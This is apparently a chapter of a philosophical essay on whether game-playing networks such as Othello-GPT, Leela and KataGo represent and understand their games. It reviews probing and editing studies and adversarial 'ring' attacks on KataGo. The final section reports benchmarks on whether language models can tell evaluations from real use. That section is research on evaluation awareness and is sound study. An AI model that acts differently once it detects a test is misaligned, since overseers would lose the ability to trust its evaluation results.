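In Othello, two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board. Every move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the current colours of many discs, and a disc can change colour several times in a game.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of Othello moves. An arbitrary symbol stood for each of the 60 squares where a player can move, and the network had to predict the next symbol. It received no board, no rules and no information about which squares are neighbours. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves, which contain no strategy to imitate. This version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time after training,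 compared with 93.29% before.

Memorization doesn't explain this. Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves, retrained the network without any of the games that began with it, and found that still only 0.02% of its predictions were illegal. So the network either kept track of the board or had found some other way to predict legal moves.

To find out, they used probes. They ran the network on many games and saved its activations, a list of 512 numbers after each of its eight layers. An ordinary program computed the true board at each point in the game. For each square, they then trained a probe to classify the square as black, white or empty from the 512 numbers, and tested it on positions not used in training. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates a score for each label by multiplying each number by a fixed weight and adding up the results.

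Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong. Slightly more complex probes, with two layers, got as few as 1.7% wrong. Li and colleagues also trained two-layer probes on a copy of the network with random weights, and these got roughly 26% wrong. This comparison tests whether the probes were working out the board for themselves from traces of the moves. If they had been, they should have done about as well on the random network.

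*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the discovery of a board representation inside an Othello-playing network to finding that a crow that calls out legal moves in your Othello game has laid out two kinds of seeds in a grid matching the board. You would conclude that the crow was following the game, but the seeds alone wouldn't establish that it based its calls on them. You could test that by swapping a seed and listening for a change in the crow's next call.

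### Editing the board

Li and colleagues did the equivalent with Othello-GPT. They paused the network halfway through a calculation and adjusted its activations in small steps until the probe reported a different state for one square, such as black instead of white. Then they let the network continue. The next layer partly restored the original colour, so they repeated the edit at each later layer. They compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

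They did this for 1,000 positions from legal play and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. On average, the network wrongly included or left out 0.12 moves per position with the edit and 2.68 without it. For another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. These boards are the more demanding test because they can't have appeared in the network's training data.

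*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) concludes that the encoded board plays a causal role in the network's predictions, and this seems right. Researchers also induce a kind of error when they edit the network's activations to encode a board that differs from the one in the real game. The network then predicts moves that are illegal in the real game. To show that the network misrepresents the board without such edits, researchers would need to check whether the illegal moves it predicts on its own follow from mistakes in the board it encodes.

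### "Mine" and "yours"

Because their linear probes failed, Li and colleagues concluded that the network encoded the board in a complicated way. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the encoding was simple, but that the probes had used the wrong categories. They trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the perspective of the player to move. These probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, whereas linear probes for black and white reached about 75%.

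The rules of Othello are the same for both players, so whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move, not on which are black. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a probe for "black" would have to reverse how it reads this encoding every turn, which a fixed weighted sum can't easily do. DeepMind encoded AlphaGo Zero's input this way from the start, but Othello-GPT developed the encoding through training.

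With the right categories, Nanda and colleagues could edit the network's representation of the board with a single addition. Each of the probe's possible answers corresponds to a fixed list of 512 numbers, and adding a multiple of the "mine" list to the activations changes an opponent's disc into one of the player's own. The network averaged 0.10 errors per position after this edit, and 0.02 when they used the "empty" list to erase a disc.

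Later studies have extended the result. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they encoded the board in very similar ways. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), other researchers have found an encoded board even in a single-layer network. Recent work such as *From States to Dynamics* (2026) still uses probes with categories like those of Nanda and colleagues.

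### Concepts in chess and Go

AlphaZero receives the whole board as input, so finding the pieces in its activations with a probe proves little. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), Thomas McGrath and colleagues instead looked for human chess concepts by training linear probes on the network at successive stages of its self-play training. According to *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a 2023 Alignment Forum post, AlphaZero came to encode many of these concepts, and the probes showed where in the network and when in training each appeared. This is evidence that the network contains the information, but not that it uses it. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) applied similar probes to AlphaZero-style networks for Hex, a game about connecting opposite sides of a board, and also tested whether the programs' play reflected the concepts.

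Probes for human concepts can find only what people already know to look for. To avoid this limit, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted patterns from AlphaZero's activations that didn't match known chess ideas (*Bridging the human-AI knowledge gap*, 2023). They selected positions that illustrated these patterns and showed four grandmasters AlphaZero's moves in some of those positions. The grandmasters then did better on new positions of the same kind. Four players are a small sample, and practice may account for some of the improvement. But if the result holds up, strong players can learn something about chess from these patterns, which would be surprising if the patterns were only a by-product of how the network calculates.

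Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, used about 10,000 Go games that volunteers had annotated for weaker players. They trained linear probes to predict from a network's activations whether the comment on a position contained a given Go term. With ELF OpenGo, a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, the probes scored 0.86 for *ko* (a repeating capture) and 0.73 for *atari*, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reviewers often don't mention an atari, so the lower score doesn't show that the network represents atari poorly. Probes for patterns that a simple program can check on the board, such as walls and eyes, averaged 0.98. Tomlin, He and Klein do not claim that the network uses any of this information.

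*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* does test whether a network uses the information it represents. It studies how Leela Zero, an open-source program that copies AlphaGo Zero's design almost exactly, handles ladders, which AlphaGo Zero learned late. A ladder normally ends in capture, but it fails if one of the defender's stones, a "ladder breaker", lies in its path. The researchers built 50 pairs of boards, one with a breaker and one without. On average, the network gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one, so it evidently distinguished the two cases.

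Leela Zero's network has 40 layers, each with 256 channels, and a channel is a 19-by-19 grid of numbers. The researchers ran the network on a board without a breaker, but replaced the numbers in channel 118 with those from the matching board with a breaker. Doing this in only the first five layers produced 79.9% of the full effect on a logarithmic scale, equivalent to lowering the probability from 39.7% to about 6%. The edit replaced 1,805 of roughly 3.7 million numbers, and no other channel had more than a fifth of channel 118's effect.

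Channel 118 meets all three conditions on these boards. It carries information about the breaker, the network uses it to choose a move, and after the edit it is wrong, because the network avoids the ladder as if there were a breaker. The evidence covers only simple, artificial ladders running in one direction. Since Leela Zero's design is so close to AlphaGo Zero's, it is reasonable to expect something similar in AlphaGo Zero, but nobody seems to have checked. Most recent studies of how networks plan are about other games.

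### Looking ahead

AlphaGo Zero's search looks ahead by design, but it is harder to tell whether a network can look ahead without search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine similar to AlphaZero, with its search switched off. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn must take it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. A network might choose the knight move without looking ahead, because the move resembles sacrifices that tend to work. If the network does look ahead, it should internally represent the rook's later move to h4.

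The network has a separate list of activations for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues changed each puzzle slightly, for example by adding a piece, so that the network preferred a different move. They then copied the activations for one square from the changed puzzle into the original. In the middle layers, copying the square of the player's second move had an average effect equivalent to lowering the correct first move's probability from 50% to 13%. For the most important other square, excluding those directly involved in the first move or the change to the puzzle, the equivalent drop was only to about 37%.

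They also found a single number that helps pass information from the later move's square to the earlier one's. The network has about 1.5 million numbers that control how information moves between squares. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this one to zero had an effect equivalent to lowering the correct move's probability from 50% to 18% or less. A probe could also read the square of the later move from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in a network with random weights.

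The puzzles were chosen because they seemed to require looking ahead, so the study doesn't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. It also doesn't show that the network compares different lines of play, as a search does. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports evidence that the network considers alternative lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly by position.

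Other networks show similar signs. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) examined an image generator that had learned to draw its next chess move. Probes predicted the opponent's reply and the follow-up move better from its activations than from a description of the board that included the correct first move. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) identified activations that carry the network's plan for moving boxes. On one very large level, the plan faded after 10 to 15 squares and the network failed. When the researchers altered the weights so that the plan extended further, the network solved it.

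A network can represent the right answer and still give the wrong one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would choose if its calculation stopped after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an earlier layer gave the correct move but the final layer gave a different one. In these puzzles, the tests of Jenner and colleagues still showed look-ahead along the winning line. Most of the "forgotten" solutions involved a sacrifice, and the final choice was usually a quieter move. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the network's activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the "forgotten" puzzles.

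So a network can use information to different degrees. In the forgotten puzzles, the winning line affects the probability of the correct move, but a learned preference for safe play outweighs it. The puzzles also support the point in *Representation in large language models* that a correct representation doesn't by itself explain success. With enough search, the full engine found the forgotten moves, which is another reason to treat the network and the search together as the player.

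### Good directions from an impossible map

A network can also make good predictions without a coherent model of what it is predicting. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested networks trained on example routes to give directions through Manhattan. The researchers reconstructed the street map that the directions implied, adding an impossible street only when no real one would fit. The maps were still incoherent, with streets that could not physically exist.

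The researchers tested whether the network could have had a perfect map and only occasionally written down a wrong turn. They took routes from the real map and added random mistakes at the network's own error rate. The map they reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one than the map reconstructed from the network's routes, so random mistakes did not fully explain the network's problem.

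In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues reported a similar gap in a network trained to predict the orbits of planets. Its predictions were accurate, but when they trained it further to predict the forces acting on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity. It had apparently learned ways to continue an orbit that were of little use for this closely related task.

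These results count against inferring a world model from good predictions, but they don't refute the Othello experiments, which rely on more than predictions. If Othello-GPT had only learned what usually follows familiar sequences, editing its activations to encode an impossible board shouldn't have made it predict the moves that would be legal there. Othello is also a much easier case, with only 64 squares and 20 million training games. So a Go network may represent simple ladders well without coherently representing what makes a group safe.

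### A bundle of local rules

In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), Lin and colleagues argued that Othello-GPT calculates the board with many separate rules, each covering a small part of it. A human player uses one rule across the whole board to work out which discs change colour, whereas the network, on their view, uses many special cases that together nearly always give the same result.

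Nanda and colleagues also found evidence that the network doesn't rely only on its representation of the board to find legal moves. They expected it to work out the board in its earlier layers and the legal moves in later ones, but from about the middle of the game it sometimes had the right moves before it had the whole board. This became more common as the board filled up. Late in the game, most of the remaining empty squares may be legal moves, so simpler clues could be enough. Yet editing the network's representation of the board still worked in 1,000 late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network seems to use both the board and simpler clues.

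Leela Zero has separate mechanisms for ladders in the four diagonal directions, although a person sees that ladders work the same way in all of them. An expert Go player who commented on the post pointed to positions in which the program misses that a large group is in atari, and concluded that such networks learn "heuristics on top of heuristics". He also suspected that they don't count literal liberties. A strong player cares more about how many moves it would realistically take to capture a group, which can be more than its number of liberties. If he is right, a probe for liberties would test for a human category that the network only approximates, as the probes for black and white discs did.

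A network that relies on many local rules can still represent the board. How a system arrives at a state is a separate question from what the state is about, and human vision may also depend on many special-purpose tricks. But relying on local rules does affect how far we should trust the representation, because a collection of special cases can fail wherever none of them applies, while one general rule for capture works on any board.

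### What an edit can prove

For a functionalist, these experiments bear directly on whether such systems have states about a game. Moves change Othello-GPT's encoded board, which in turn influences the moves the network predicts. The encoded board therefore has roughly the role that keeping track of the board has for a human player, whereas Block's lookup table has no encoded board to edit.

Othello-GPT was trained only to predict the next symbol, and its input never mentions the colour of a disc, yet it encodes the colours. This also counts against Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that a language model's beliefs, if it had any, would only be about which pieces of text follow which.

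A functionalist can't conclude much from these studies about the other senses of "knows it is playing Go". None of them looked for a state that represents the activity *as* a game, and none bears on consciousness. They also reveal little about what goals the networks have, if any. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that probing suits states like beliefs, which researchers can compare with the facts, but that it isn't obvious how to extend the method to goals.

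Searle would say that the board in Othello-GPT is one more pattern that people interpret. Researchers chose the labels, trained the probes to produce them and called the result a board. In his view, symbols and meanings depend on an observer, so the network itself contains only electrical activity.

Causal editing weakens this reply considerably. The researchers' interpretation of Othello-GPT could have turned out wrong, unlike the pairing of a wall's molecules with a program's steps. They used it to predict how the network would respond to thousands of altered boards, including impossible ones, and the responses mostly matched. They also could not impose whatever categories they liked, because linear probes worked well for "mine" and "yours" but badly for black and white.

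*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* reports that Leela Zero stores information about passing along one edge of its internal grid. From this, the researchers predicted that the network would be more likely to pass in a certain position than in the same position rotated, although the two are equivalent in Go. The probability of passing was two to three times higher. It is hard to see how an interpretation that existed only in the researchers' minds could have predicted this.

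However, an edit can't show what the structure is *about*. If people used Othello-GPT's 60 symbols for something else with exactly the same rules, every edit would have the same effect. Such experiments therefore couldn't settle whether the general's copy of AlphaGo Zero has states about Go or about a military campaign.

The edits also don't answer Searle's argument about the person in the room. Suppose someone secretly replaces about 1,800 numbers among the papers of the woman in the Go room. She hands out a different move, as if there were a ladder breaker, and still has no idea what a ladder is. Defenders of the systems reply would expect this. Searle can still hold that a state is about something only if it is conscious or could become so, but he can no longer support this claim about consciousness by saying that the patterns in the network exist only for the people who look at them.

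## Understanding as dependable grasp: when superhuman Go programs lose

A Go program could have states about the board without understanding what happens on it. Philosophers of knowledge usually describe understanding as a grasp of how things are connected, which lets someone handle new cases and work out what would happen if something changed. A beginner may know that a corner group is dead, meaning that its owner can't save it, because her teacher told her. Her teacher understands why it is dead and can tell her whether it would live if one stone were a point further left.

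Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2016), treats this kind of understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who has it can follow an explanation, put it in her own words, and draw the right conclusion from the facts, and a different one when the facts differ. A Go program can't explain anything, but researchers can test it for the other abilities by altering a position and checking whether its evaluation changes as it should.

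A player can be skilled without much understanding if she relies on habits that work against her usual opponents. Understanding in this sense also doesn't require a conscious feeling of insight, which is a poor guide to it. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and the ratings fell once people had tried to explain how the devices worked. We can therefore investigate whether a Go program understands capture without first settling whether it is conscious.

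### Training an opponent for KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo, in order to find positions that KataGo misjudges. The adversary learned much as KataGo had, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, though it had no access to the network's weights. It began by playing randomly against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to stronger versions as it improved.

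The first adversary exploited a scoring technicality. Under the computer rules in use, KataGo got no points for an area that still contained enemy stones, even hopeless ones. When playing without search, KataGo passed too early, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with the adversary ahead. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and this adversary lost every game, so its earlier wins had shown little about whether KataGo understands capture.

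They repeated the training against the modified KataGo, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. The new adversary won all 1,048 games when the modified KataGo played without search. When KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, which they estimate makes it much stronger than the best human players, the adversary still won 95.7% of 1,052 games. It also beat the unmodified KataGo in 97.3% of games at that setting, in 82% of 50 games at a million simulations, and in 72% of 50 games at ten million. Ten million simulations can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

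The adversary is otherwise a poor player. On a public Go server it reached about 17 kyu, a novice's rank. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, reports that Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice himself, beat it convincingly. The adversary therefore wins by getting KataGo to build a ring, which exploits a specific weakness in the program.

### The ring

Wang and colleagues describe a game in which KataGo played Black. Before move 10, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90%, and a strong human in its position would also have had a large advantage. At move 20, White began to build a square of four stones in one quarter of the board, which players would normally regard as dead. Black gradually surrounded the square with a ring of stones. From move 74, White slowly built a wall around the ring. Until White played move 189, Black could have saved the ring with an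 easy move, but it played elsewhere and lost the ring and the game.

A human player can see the danger because she knows that a ring, like any other group, is captured when it runs out of liberties. With white stones on both sides of her ring, she would start counting the moves each side needs to make a capture. Suppose she is playing Black and it is her turn. White needs five more moves to capture her ring, and she needs three to capture the white stones inside it. She can play elsewhere twice and still win the race. If she does so a third time, White needs only two more moves and captures the ring first.

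Tseng, McLean and colleagues say in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) that an amateur could defend against such attacks almost every time by capturing the inner stones, which have few liberties and no way to escape. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. This estimate often collapsed just one move before KataGo lost the ring.

Wang and colleagues also took positions with a complete ring and broke the ring by changing the colour of one stone or two neighbouring stones. In a position they constructed, the change made no difference to the score, to any stone's liberties or to the best next moves. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. Both boards are about equally odd, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain this. KataGo's evaluation depends on whether the group links back to itself, even though that makes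 no difference to the position.

KataGo's creator, David Wu, suspects that the network evaluates groups by a local method. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which information travels mainly between nearby points, one layer at a time. Such a network could estimate a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. This would work for a group that branches like a tree, but in a ring the total could travel around the loop, so that the same liberties are counted again. Nobody has confirmed that KataGo works this way.

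More search helps, but not reliably. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made a losing move after 1,600 simulations. With 500,000 simulations, it found a winning move in eight of them. They then tried five harder positions, from games that KataGo had lost while using a million simulations per move. It still chose a losing move in all five after a billion simulations.

A person can use the same trick. Kellin Pelrine, another of the researchers, learned it by studying the adversary's games. The Financial Times described him as one level below the top amateur ranking. Playing without a computer's help, he won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based bot that was then the strongest on its server. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost never let a human professional lose. He had learned a general pattern that the program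 handles badly. Memorising a sequence of moves wouldn't have worked, because the bot could vary its replies.

### Attempts at repair

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions with rings, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning, so Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries against the updated networks.

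They also tried two defences of their own. In one, they alternated between training a defender and training an attacker for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. The table gives the share of games won by adversaries trained or retrained against each defended program.

| Defence | 4,096 simulations per move | 65,536 simulations per move |
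|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | 65% | 27% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 network | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | not reported | 78% |

The attackers in the first three rows all used rings and needed 9% to 26% as much computation as the programs they beat. Pelrine learned one of the attacks on the December 2023 network and used it to beat KataGo, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, another page of the project's website.

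In the nine-round experiment, each defender learned to win more than 95% of its games against the previous attacker. The next attacker then changed the ring's size or position, or the stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues say these changes barely affect how hard the ring is for a human to handle. The defence training also seems to have weakened ordinary play, because the KataGo network that training started from won 66% of its games against the final defender.

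The transformer result is evidence that the weakness does not come only from the way convolutional networks pass information. The original adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 simulations, without training against it. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to learn to judge a ring. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) presents a network that combines convolutional and transformer designs, which Tseng and colleagues describe as more robust but still vulnerable.

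One of the adversaries used a "gift" attack, which was unrelated to rings. It got KataGo's December 2023 network to give away two stones for no benefit, in a position where the rule against repetition then stopped KataGo from recapturing. The attack won 91% of games at 512 simulations but worked less well against deeper search.

No later published program seems to have withstood a newly trained attacker. Researchers have also applied the method to other systems. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests move-predicting networks against an opponent that picks the legal move most likely to prompt an illegal reply.

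### Could a player who understood capture lose like this?

The ring suggests a simple argument that KataGo doesn't understand capture:

1. Someone who understands capture can apply the rule to a group of any shape.
2. KataGo misjudges rings that it would judge correctly if one stone broke the loop.
3. Therefore KataGo does not understand capture.

The experiments support the premise about KataGo well. The premise about understanding is more doubtful, because human experts have blind spots too. Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet reported in 2008 that strong chess players who had found a familiar checkmate in a position overlooked a quicker one. The players said they were looking for something better, but their eyes kept returning to squares that mattered for the first solution. Nobody would conclude that they didn't understand checkmate, since such players found the quicker mate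 when the familiar one wasn't available.

KataGo's failure is similar in one way, since it also evaluates the position well again once the ring is broken. But the chess players could see the quicker mate as soon as someone pointed it out, and their lapse wouldn't have lost them the game to a beginner. A novice can learn to defend against the ring in a few minutes, whereas KataGo still lost to new versions of the attack after more than a year of training on examples.

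A further objection is that the contest was unfair. No one can train for millions of games against a frozen copy of Lee Sedol, so we don't know what weaknesses that would expose, and we can't conclude that people have none comparable to KataGo's. But KataGo's evaluation of the ring is wrong regardless of how the position was found. Lee Sedol would also presumably notice after two or three such defeats that something was wrong.

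Avoiding the trap doesn't prove understanding either. While training the adversary, Wang and colleagues noticed that one early version of KataGo began to lose to it less often. They suspected that this version hadn't detected the danger and was making many unnecessary defensive moves, as beginners do, some of which happened to save the group. Tseng and colleagues' standard for robustness allows for this. A program fails the standard if a person of ordinary skill could take over at some point and "consistently and intentionally" do substantially better. The word "intentionally" excludes people who are saved by a habit they would drop if they knew more.

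The argument shows that KataGo's grasp of capture has gaps, but not that it has no grasp at all. KataGo handles capture very well in almost every position in ordinary play, including positions nobody has seen before. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an explainer of the research for general readers, considers whether KataGo has nearly the right concept with a few bugs, or endless miscalibrations. The nine rounds of repair suggest the second, at least for rings, because correcting one version didn't correct the next. If KataGo had been one small fix away from the general rule, we would expect thousands of examples to have taught it that rule.

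KataGo as a whole has the capture rule available, because the software that runs its search applies the rule correctly to every ring. The program's estimate also recovers once the search gets close enough to the capture. But the network's judgment of a position doesn't fully reflect what the rule implies. A person can likewise know the rules of Go perfectly and understand very little about a position.

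### Correct definitions, wrong applications

Language models can have the opposite problem, explaining a rule correctly and then failing to apply it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) named this after Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said the word didn't rhyme.

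Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people, despite covering only a tiny part of a subject, because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set of such questions a *keystone* if any person who answers them all correctly must understand the concept. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it answers the keystone questions correctly but still gets other uses of the concept wrong.

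Mancoridis and colleagues treated a correct definition as a keystone and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then measured how often the models misapplied concepts they had defined correctly. The models failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example that met certain conditions, and equally often when asked to edit one. When asked whether something was an example of the concept, they had an error score of 0.55, on a scale where guessing scores 1. Guessing is wrong half the time, so about 28% of their answers were wrong.

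A model might misapply a concept because it has a consistent but wrong idea of it, or because it uses the concept inconsistently. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce examples and later to judge them. GPT-4o's judgments conflicted with its own examples in about 32% of cases, and o3-mini's in under 2%. DeepSeek-R1's judgments also rarely conflicted with its examples, but it misapplied concepts about as often as the other models, so consistency didn't guarantee correctness.

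These results come from models released in early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the tasks to people for comparison. They argue from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, but a correct definition may not show understanding even in people. Some physics students can state Newton's third law and still think that a truck pushes harder on a car than the car pushes on the truck. Mancoridis and colleagues partly address this by also requiring several correct applications before they credit a model with the concept. With this stricter requirement, the models' later performance was only modestly better.

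Their formal definition is also very strict, because even one mistake means the model lacks the concept. People who understand rhyme still sometimes write a bad line. The measured error rates are more informative than the definition, because mistakes in 40% of tasks are hard to dismiss as slips.

The idea of a keystone also helps explain why the ring is so surprising. Beating top professionals would be a keystone for a human Go player, because anyone who could do it would also know how to save an encircled group. We naturally but wrongly infer the same about KataGo. The language model LoGos finds strong moves but often calls the wrong ones "atari", which shows that a single system can also play well without using Go terms correctly.

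### Kinds and degrees of understanding

If understanding can have gaps, it may be a mistake to ask whether a system simply has it. Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer suggested in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2023) that there may be several kinds of understanding, suited to different problems. People rely on concepts and causal models that they can build from limited experience, while large networks use correlations in enormous amounts of data. Mitchell and Krakauer expected statistical models to do better where such data exist, and human intelligence to do better where knowledge is limited and causal mechanisms are strong. KataGo fits this description fairly well. It judges ordinary positions better than any professional, but a person with one clear rule does better with a ring of stones. But if any successful use of correlations counts as a kind of understanding,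 it is hard to say what would count as lacking it.

Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz offer more specific criteria in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), based on what researchers find inside a network. They distinguish three levels of understanding. At the first, a network has an internal feature that connects the different appearances of one thing. At the second, it keeps track of facts about the world as they change, as Othello-GPT keeps track of the discs. At the third, principled understanding, it has a compact mechanism that connects many facts, so it no longer needs to store them separately. Their example of this third level is a small network that learned to add numbers on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. It first memorised the sums in its training data and later developed a general method that also worked for new ones.

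By these criteria, KataGo's network probably has the first two levels of understanding for many features of the board, but its failure with rings is evidence against principled understanding of capture. Beckmann and Queloz emphasise that a model may use a general mechanism alongside many shortcuts, so finding such a mechanism wouldn't show that the model always relies on it. KataGo could therefore still have a general mechanism for capture that a shortcut overrides when it faces a ring.

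Daniel Dennett described cases like these as "competence without comprehension". In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he compared a termite mound with Antoni Gaudí's Sagrada Família church in Barcelona. The two look very similar, and there are good reasons for the shape of each, but only Gaudí had reasons in mind. Similarly, there is a good reason for KataGo to save a group that is about to die, whether or not anything in KataGo represents that reason.

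Dennett thought that comprehension comes in degrees and is made of further competences, such as representing one's reasons, noticing when they don't apply and explaining them to someone else. He didn't think it was an extra ingredient that people have and termites lack. This may leave out what it is like to see that a group is in trouble, but that is a question about consciousness, not grasp. On his account, a human amateur has some competences that KataGo lacks. She plays far worse in almost every position, but she can recognise the danger in a ring she has never seen, change her plan because of it, and tell another player why.

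## Knowing one's situation: a game, a test or the real world

A Go player usually knows why she is looking at a position, and this changes how she treats it. If it is a problem in a book, she knows it has a solution and keeps searching until she finds it. If the same position comes up in a match, there may be no good move, and she has to decide how long to look for one. If her teacher has set it up to test her, she may suspect a trick.

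AlphaGo Zero's network has no information about which situation it is in. Suppose the same sequence of moves occurs in a training game, in a public match, and while an engineer looks for a fault in the software. The 17 input grids contain the same ones and zeros each time, so the network calculates the same numbers. A state can carry information about the situation only if it varies with the situation, and nothing in the network does. In a match, the surrounding software may have a time limit, but it uses the limit only to decide when to stop searching.

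The grids do contain a possible clue, because they show the seven preceding positions, and a human opponent's moves may differ from AlphaGo Zero's own. But the program trained only against itself, so its training never included this difference or rewarded detecting it. The grid for the opponent's stones looks the same whoever placed them, so it doesn't represent an opponent either. The program also has no state that stands for a war or a game, so the general who uses a copy of it to model encirclements hasn't tricked it into mistaking a war for a game.

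A language model has much more information about its situation than AlphaGo Zero does. It learned from text that includes the rules of Go, reports of matches, exam papers, and articles about language models and how companies test them. Its input can also include instructions, dates and responses from software that describe its current situation. So if its states are about anything, some could represent that it is playing a game or taking a test. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it could also be wrong about this.

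### Measuring situational awareness

Situational awareness is a system's information about what it is and what circumstances it is in, such as whether someone is testing it. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) divides it into five levels. At the first, a system can identify itself as an AI. At the second, it can tell contexts apart, such as a test and ordinary use. At the third, it understands how it was trained. At the fourth, it reasons about what its outputs will mean for its own future, and at the fifth, it predicts its own behaviour. The levels needn't come in this order. For example, a simple program could recognize many tests by looking for multiple-choice questions, without identifying itself as anything.

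In 2024, Rudolf Laine and colleagues made an early attempt to measure situational awareness, using questions about models and their circumstances. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes the questions as covering seven components. In one, models classify short excerpts as coming from a test or from deployment, meaning ordinary use. It is harder to interpret a model's answers about what it is, because developers can train it to give the right ones.

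In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues studied whether models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 transcripts of both kinds from 61 sources and asked nine models to classify them. The usual score for this task, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. According to Li and colleagues, the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model used software tools. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that even the best model did worse than a simple human baseline.

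Li and colleagues revised this method. They used 413 transcripts from tests, 333 from real use, and 20 questions, four of them from Needham's study. One question was whether an exchange was meant to produce something useful or to measure performance. For each model, they chose the set of up to five questions that worked best on a sample. If a model gives the "test" answer to four of five questions about a transcript, the transcript scores 0.8. The twelve models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest had the highest AUROC of that company's models.

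Some of this ability depends on cues that have little to do with testing. In real coding sessions, which model had written the replies accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. Every model rated sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. The answers also depended on the question. On two sets of test transcripts, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motivation behind the exchange, but usually did when asked about its origin. Both answers could be reasonable, since a test can consist of realistic work, but they make it hard to say that GPT-5.4 simply believed, or didn't believe, that these were tests.

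A model may judge that a transcript comes from a test without recognising that its own current conversation is one. The philosopher John Perry described a similar gap in his own thinking. He once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was the shopper. He had known all along that someone was making a mess, but he checked his own trolley only when he thought "I am making a mess". Li and colleagues regard their scores as an upper bound because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. They also assume that models answer honestly, which they did not test.

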